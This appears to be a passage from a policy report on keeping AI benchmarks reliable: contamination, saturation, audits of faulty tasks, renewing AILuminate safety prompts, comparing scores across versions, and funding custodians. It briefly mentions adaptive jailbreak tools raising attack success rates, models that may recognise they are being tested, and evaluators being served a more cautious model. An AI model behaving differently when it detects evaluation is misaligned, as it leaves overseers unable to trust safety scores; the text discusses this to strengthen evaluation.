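Exposure is the most obvious problem. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, in August 2024 and dropped it about 18 months later, in February 2026, explaining in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it was increasingly contaminated. Private questions last longer only if the custodian limits their use or keeps replacing them. According to Truong and colleagues, Scale AI blocks models that may already have seen its prompts through an API. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year so that its main results come from fresh tasks.

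Like ARC Prize, Epoch AI looks for exposure by comparing scores on two sets of questions. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* does this for a model from OpenAI, which has access to much of the benchmark. In Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch had held back the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so a gap there would need to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant, and the check could easily miss a moderate leak.

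A test set also becomes less useful when models reach the top score. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch had kept private, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch had corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 in between, but those changes could explain less than half of the rise.

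Custodians can see saturation coming. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the best single-run score on Tiers 1–3 was 29%, but models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. A custodian that tracks the share of problems solved at least once can order harder questions before single-run scores reach the ceiling.

The Erdős benchmark needs no secret answer key, because nobody knew the answers when Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems, and a program called Lean checks the proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The test still becomes less useful over time, since Epoch now lists 17 of the problems as solved and later models can train on the solutions. Safety evaluators can't copy the method, because no program can prove that an answer to a harmful request is safe.

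A test set ages in a third way when threats or products change. AILuminate tests one prompt and one reply at a time, and leaves out expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues report a pilot by the company PRISM Eval in which an adaptive tool raised its attack success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A model could keep passing the fixed prompts while attackers moved on to tools like this, or while its developer turned it from a chatbot into an agent that can spend money. Nobody could see this problem from the scores alone, so somebody has to compare the prompts regularly with recent incidents and products.

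### What does a perfect safety score mean?

If a model solves every problem in a mathematics test, the custodian can write harder ones. A perfect score on a safety test is more ambiguous, because the model may be safe, or it may have trained on the questions, recognised that it was being tested, or faced only attacks that people no longer use.

AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", allows violations in at most 0.1% of answers, or 12 out of 12,000. Its automatic judges tend to err by marking safe answers as unsafe. If they did this to only 1% of answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to have about 120 violations and miss the top grade.

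The other four grades depend on a comparison:

relative ratio = (model's violation rate) / (reference violation rate).

MLCommons sets the reference rate at the higher of the violation rates of the two safest small open models it can find. It then divides a model's violation rate by the reference rate. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is graded "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more is graded "Poor". If a model and the reference both have a violation rate of 2%, the model is "Good". If the reference rate later falls to 0.5%, the same model becomes "Poor". This keeps the grades demanding as the industry improves. But the reference rate would also fall if the small open models had trained on leaked prompts, and honest competitors would then get worse grades.

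To find out whether a high score reflects a safe model or a stale test, a custodian can first run the questions on a model known to be less safe. MLCommons included OLMo, an older model with less safety training, partly for this reason. If the less safe model fails often, the questions can still detect unsafe behaviour. The custodian can then give the high-scoring model new questions of the same kind. If it fails none of 300 old questions and six of 300 new ones, the difference is barely statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.03), and the custodian should suspect a leak or a difference in difficulty. A smaller difference would be inconclusive.

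### How long do existing tests last?

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, scored 26 AI benchmarks on longevity and four other qualities. Their system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. Each failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and each precaution reduces one or both. Letting developers run a test as often as they like, for example, has a severity of 0.8. Refusing to run tests on demand reduces its likelihood by 70%, so a benchmark that does this earns

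0.8 − (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.56 points.

The researchers add up the points for each quality and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity and the private ARC-AGI set scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, mainly because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. MLCommons gives the median as 5, though the median of the scores in the paper is 5.5.

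MLCommons calls BenchRisk "independent", which is misleading. Six of BenchRisk's eleven authors are also listed as AILuminate authors, and McGregor and colleagues mark this overlap in their table of scores. The AILuminate paper also contains an early version of the BenchRisk questionnaire, so MLCommons knew many of the criteria well before the scores appeared.

The scores are expert judgments about precautions, and nobody has yet shown that they predict how long a benchmark lasts. Five reviewers who separately assessed one benchmark agreed only moderately. McGregor's team compared longevity scores with how fast models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI set, but the team considers seven benchmarks too few for a conclusion. AILuminate's score of 75 is good evidence that MLCommons takes more precautions than most, but it doesn't mean that AILuminate's prompts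 will last 15 times as long as a typical benchmark's.

### MLCommons' plan for replacing prompts

In April 2026 MLCommons announced a system for renewing AILuminate and said it would build the first parts that year. The system will calculate statistics for every prompt and replace prompts based on those statistics instead of on a fixed schedule. Candidates for replacement include prompts that every model passes, prompts that no longer separate safer models from less safe ones, and prompts whose results have become closely correlated.

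The statistics come from item response theory, which exam boards use for the SAT and for medical licensing exams. In one common version, the probability that a model answers a prompt safely is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's overall safety, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The information that one answer provides about *θ* is *a*<sup>2</sup>*P*(1 − *P*). If *a* is 2, a prompt that the model answers safely half the time provides 1 unit of information. A prompt that it answers safely 99% of the time provides about 0.04.

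Some prompts that every model passes are worth keeping in a safety test, even though by this measure the custodian should retire them. A request for instructions to make nerve gas is still important even if every current model refuses it, because a later one might not. Removing easy prompts also makes models look worse. Suppose that a model fails three of 300 prompts, or 1%. The custodian replaces 200 of the prompts it passed with harder ones, and the model fails ten of those. Its failure rate is now 4.3%, although the model hasn't changed. The custodian could avoid confusion by keeping a group of easy prompts and reporting the results on them separately.

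Each time MLCommons adds prompts from its reserve or retires old ones, it plans to recalculate how well the set covers the twelve hazard categories, the range of difficulty and the variety of language. It would then instruct the people who write the next batch to fill any gaps.

MLCommons wants to recruit prompt writers from its own staff, volunteers from member organisations, verified members of the public and hired specialists, as well as from contracted suppliers. It will record who wrote each prompt, when and why. Better records would help because accounts of the existing prompts conflict. MLCommons describes them as "human-authored", but McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to write prompts. More writers should produce more varied prompts, but more people will also know part of a secret test. Volunteers who work for an AI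 developer should not write prompts that will be used to test their employer's models.

People will also review the answers that are difficult for the automatic judges. MLCommons argues that these often come from the most important prompts, because they lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. It plans to report how much of the prompt set qualified reviewers have checked.

Finally, MLCommons makes agreements with providers to authorise its tests, because thousands of dangerous requests from an ordinary account would trigger a provider's abuse filters. But the provider then knows which account belongs to the evaluator and could give it a more cautious version of the model. A custodian could check for this by also sending some milder prompts through an ordinary account and comparing the answers.

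### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Once a custodian has replaced some questions, a lower failure rate may mean a safer model or an easier test. This ambiguity doesn't affect a single test of a transfer claim, because both versions of the model answer the same questions. But a regulator that wants to compare this year's models with last year's needs a way to account for any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

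The simplest way is to run older models on the new questions. Epoch did this for a selection of models after revising FrontierMath in June 2026. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Smaller repairs need less work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that Epoch found in January 2026. One had a fault in its grading program, so Epoch could regrade the stored answers. The other had an error in the problem itself, and Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4.

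If the custodian can't rerun every old model, it can use a few reference models to estimate the difference in difficulty between the old and new questions. Suppose the reference models fail 10% of the old questions and 14% of the new ones. Their odds of failure rise from 0.111 to 0.163, a factor of about 1.47. If a new model fails 7% of the new questions, its odds of failure are 0.075. Dividing by 1.47 gives 0.051, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 5% on the old set. The calculation assumes that the new questions raise every model's odds of failure by the same factor.

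The custodian can also compare results on questions that appear in both sets. In the illustration above, 200 of the 300 questions stay the same from one quarter to the next. But this method can hide a leak. If a model has trained on the old questions, it will do unusually well on them, and the custodian may conclude that the new questions are harder. Reference models with downloadable weights are safer, because the custodian can keep a copy from before any leak and because developers can withdraw closed models at any time.

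Small errors accumulate over a series of links. If each quarterly link has an independent error of one percentage point, the typical error after eight quarters is √8, or about 2.8 points. MLCommons partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to label results from retired versions of AILuminate as obsolete. This also stops them from advertising a score on an easier old version.

### Mistakes that nobody outside can see

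Sealing a test hides its errors along with its questions. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

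Public tests have mistakes too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the test OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

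The errors in SWE-Bench Pro could make a model look better or worse. Some tasks rejected correct programs for lacking a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Others had weak tests that accepted incomplete programs. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, which would be impossible if the broken 30% rejected every answer.

FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro are too different for their error rates to show whether private tests have more mistakes than public ones. It is clearer that more people can look for mistakes in a public test. An outsider also audited SWE-Bench Pro and reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The maintainers did not reply, but other people could read the criticism and check the tasks. Nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could have checked most of the FrontierMath problems.

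AI now makes such audits much cheaper, but a custodian that sends sealed questions to a commercial model for checking may leak them, so it should use an open model on its own computers. It should also expect to discard many questions. If reviewers rejected 30% of new ones, the custodian in the illustration would have to order about 570 to get 400 good ones, and would pay about $286,000 for writing instead of $200,000.

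### Should custodians release retired questions?

Delayed release would let outsiders look for mistakes without spoiling the test, and check the questions against the hash that the custodian published at the start. MLCommons has reserved the right to publish its prompts. NIST is more cautious. Truong and colleagues note that it often keeps its test data secret even after an evaluation is over.

Because of the delay, outsiders may find an error in a question too late to affect the decision to release a model. In the illustration, a question stays in use for nine months if the custodian always retires the oldest ones first. If the custodian then waits another six months to publish it, outsiders may not find the error until 15 months after the question first affected a score. The custodian can still correct the record, but by then the model may already have millions of users.

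Attackers can also learn from released questions, and developers can train on them, so a custodian should never release the most dangerous ones and should show them only to a few outside experts.

For the rest, a random sample may be enough, but the custodian should draw it from the whole set before deciding which questions to retire. Releasing only the questions it had dropped for poor performance would make the set look worse than it was, and releasing only the best ones would make it look better. Releasing a small random sample seems better than releasing everything or nothing, provided that the custodian pays for replacements.

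### Who pays?

Developers could pay the custodian a fee for each test. The custodian's income would then grow with its workload, but it would depend on the companies it grades. A developer that disliked its score could switch to a more lenient custodian. Truong and colleagues warn that evaluators who sell access or consulting may gradually shape a test to suit their clients. Charging a fixed fee in advance prevents a developer from refusing to pay after a bad result, but it doesn't stop the developer from choosing another custodian next time.

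Donations don't tie the custodian's income to particular tests. ARC Prize accepts computing credits from AI companies as well as money. Epoch used free credits from OpenAI to run GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. Such gifts make expensive research possible. Rules like ARC Prize's can stop a donor from changing a result, but the staff may still worry about whether the donor will give again next year.

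Government money makes a custodian less dependent on developers, as it does for NIST. But a legislature can cut the budget, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome bad results. Because questions need constant replacement, even a short interruption in funding could leave the custodian with an ageing test set. A reserve of a year's spending would give it time to find other funding.

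A levy would require every large developer to contribute, regardless of its score or whether it took the test. Ten companies sharing the illustrative budget of $1 million would pay $100,000 each. ARC Prize normally tests commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month. The levy would be less than 0.1% of such a company's annual revenue. Developers could still lobby for a lower rate or for seats on the custodian's board, but none could punish a bad result by withdrawing its money.

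A levy protects the custodian's independence better than the other options, but it needs a law. Until there is one, a custodian can take money from several sources and limit the share from each, so that it can still afford new questions if it loses any one of them.
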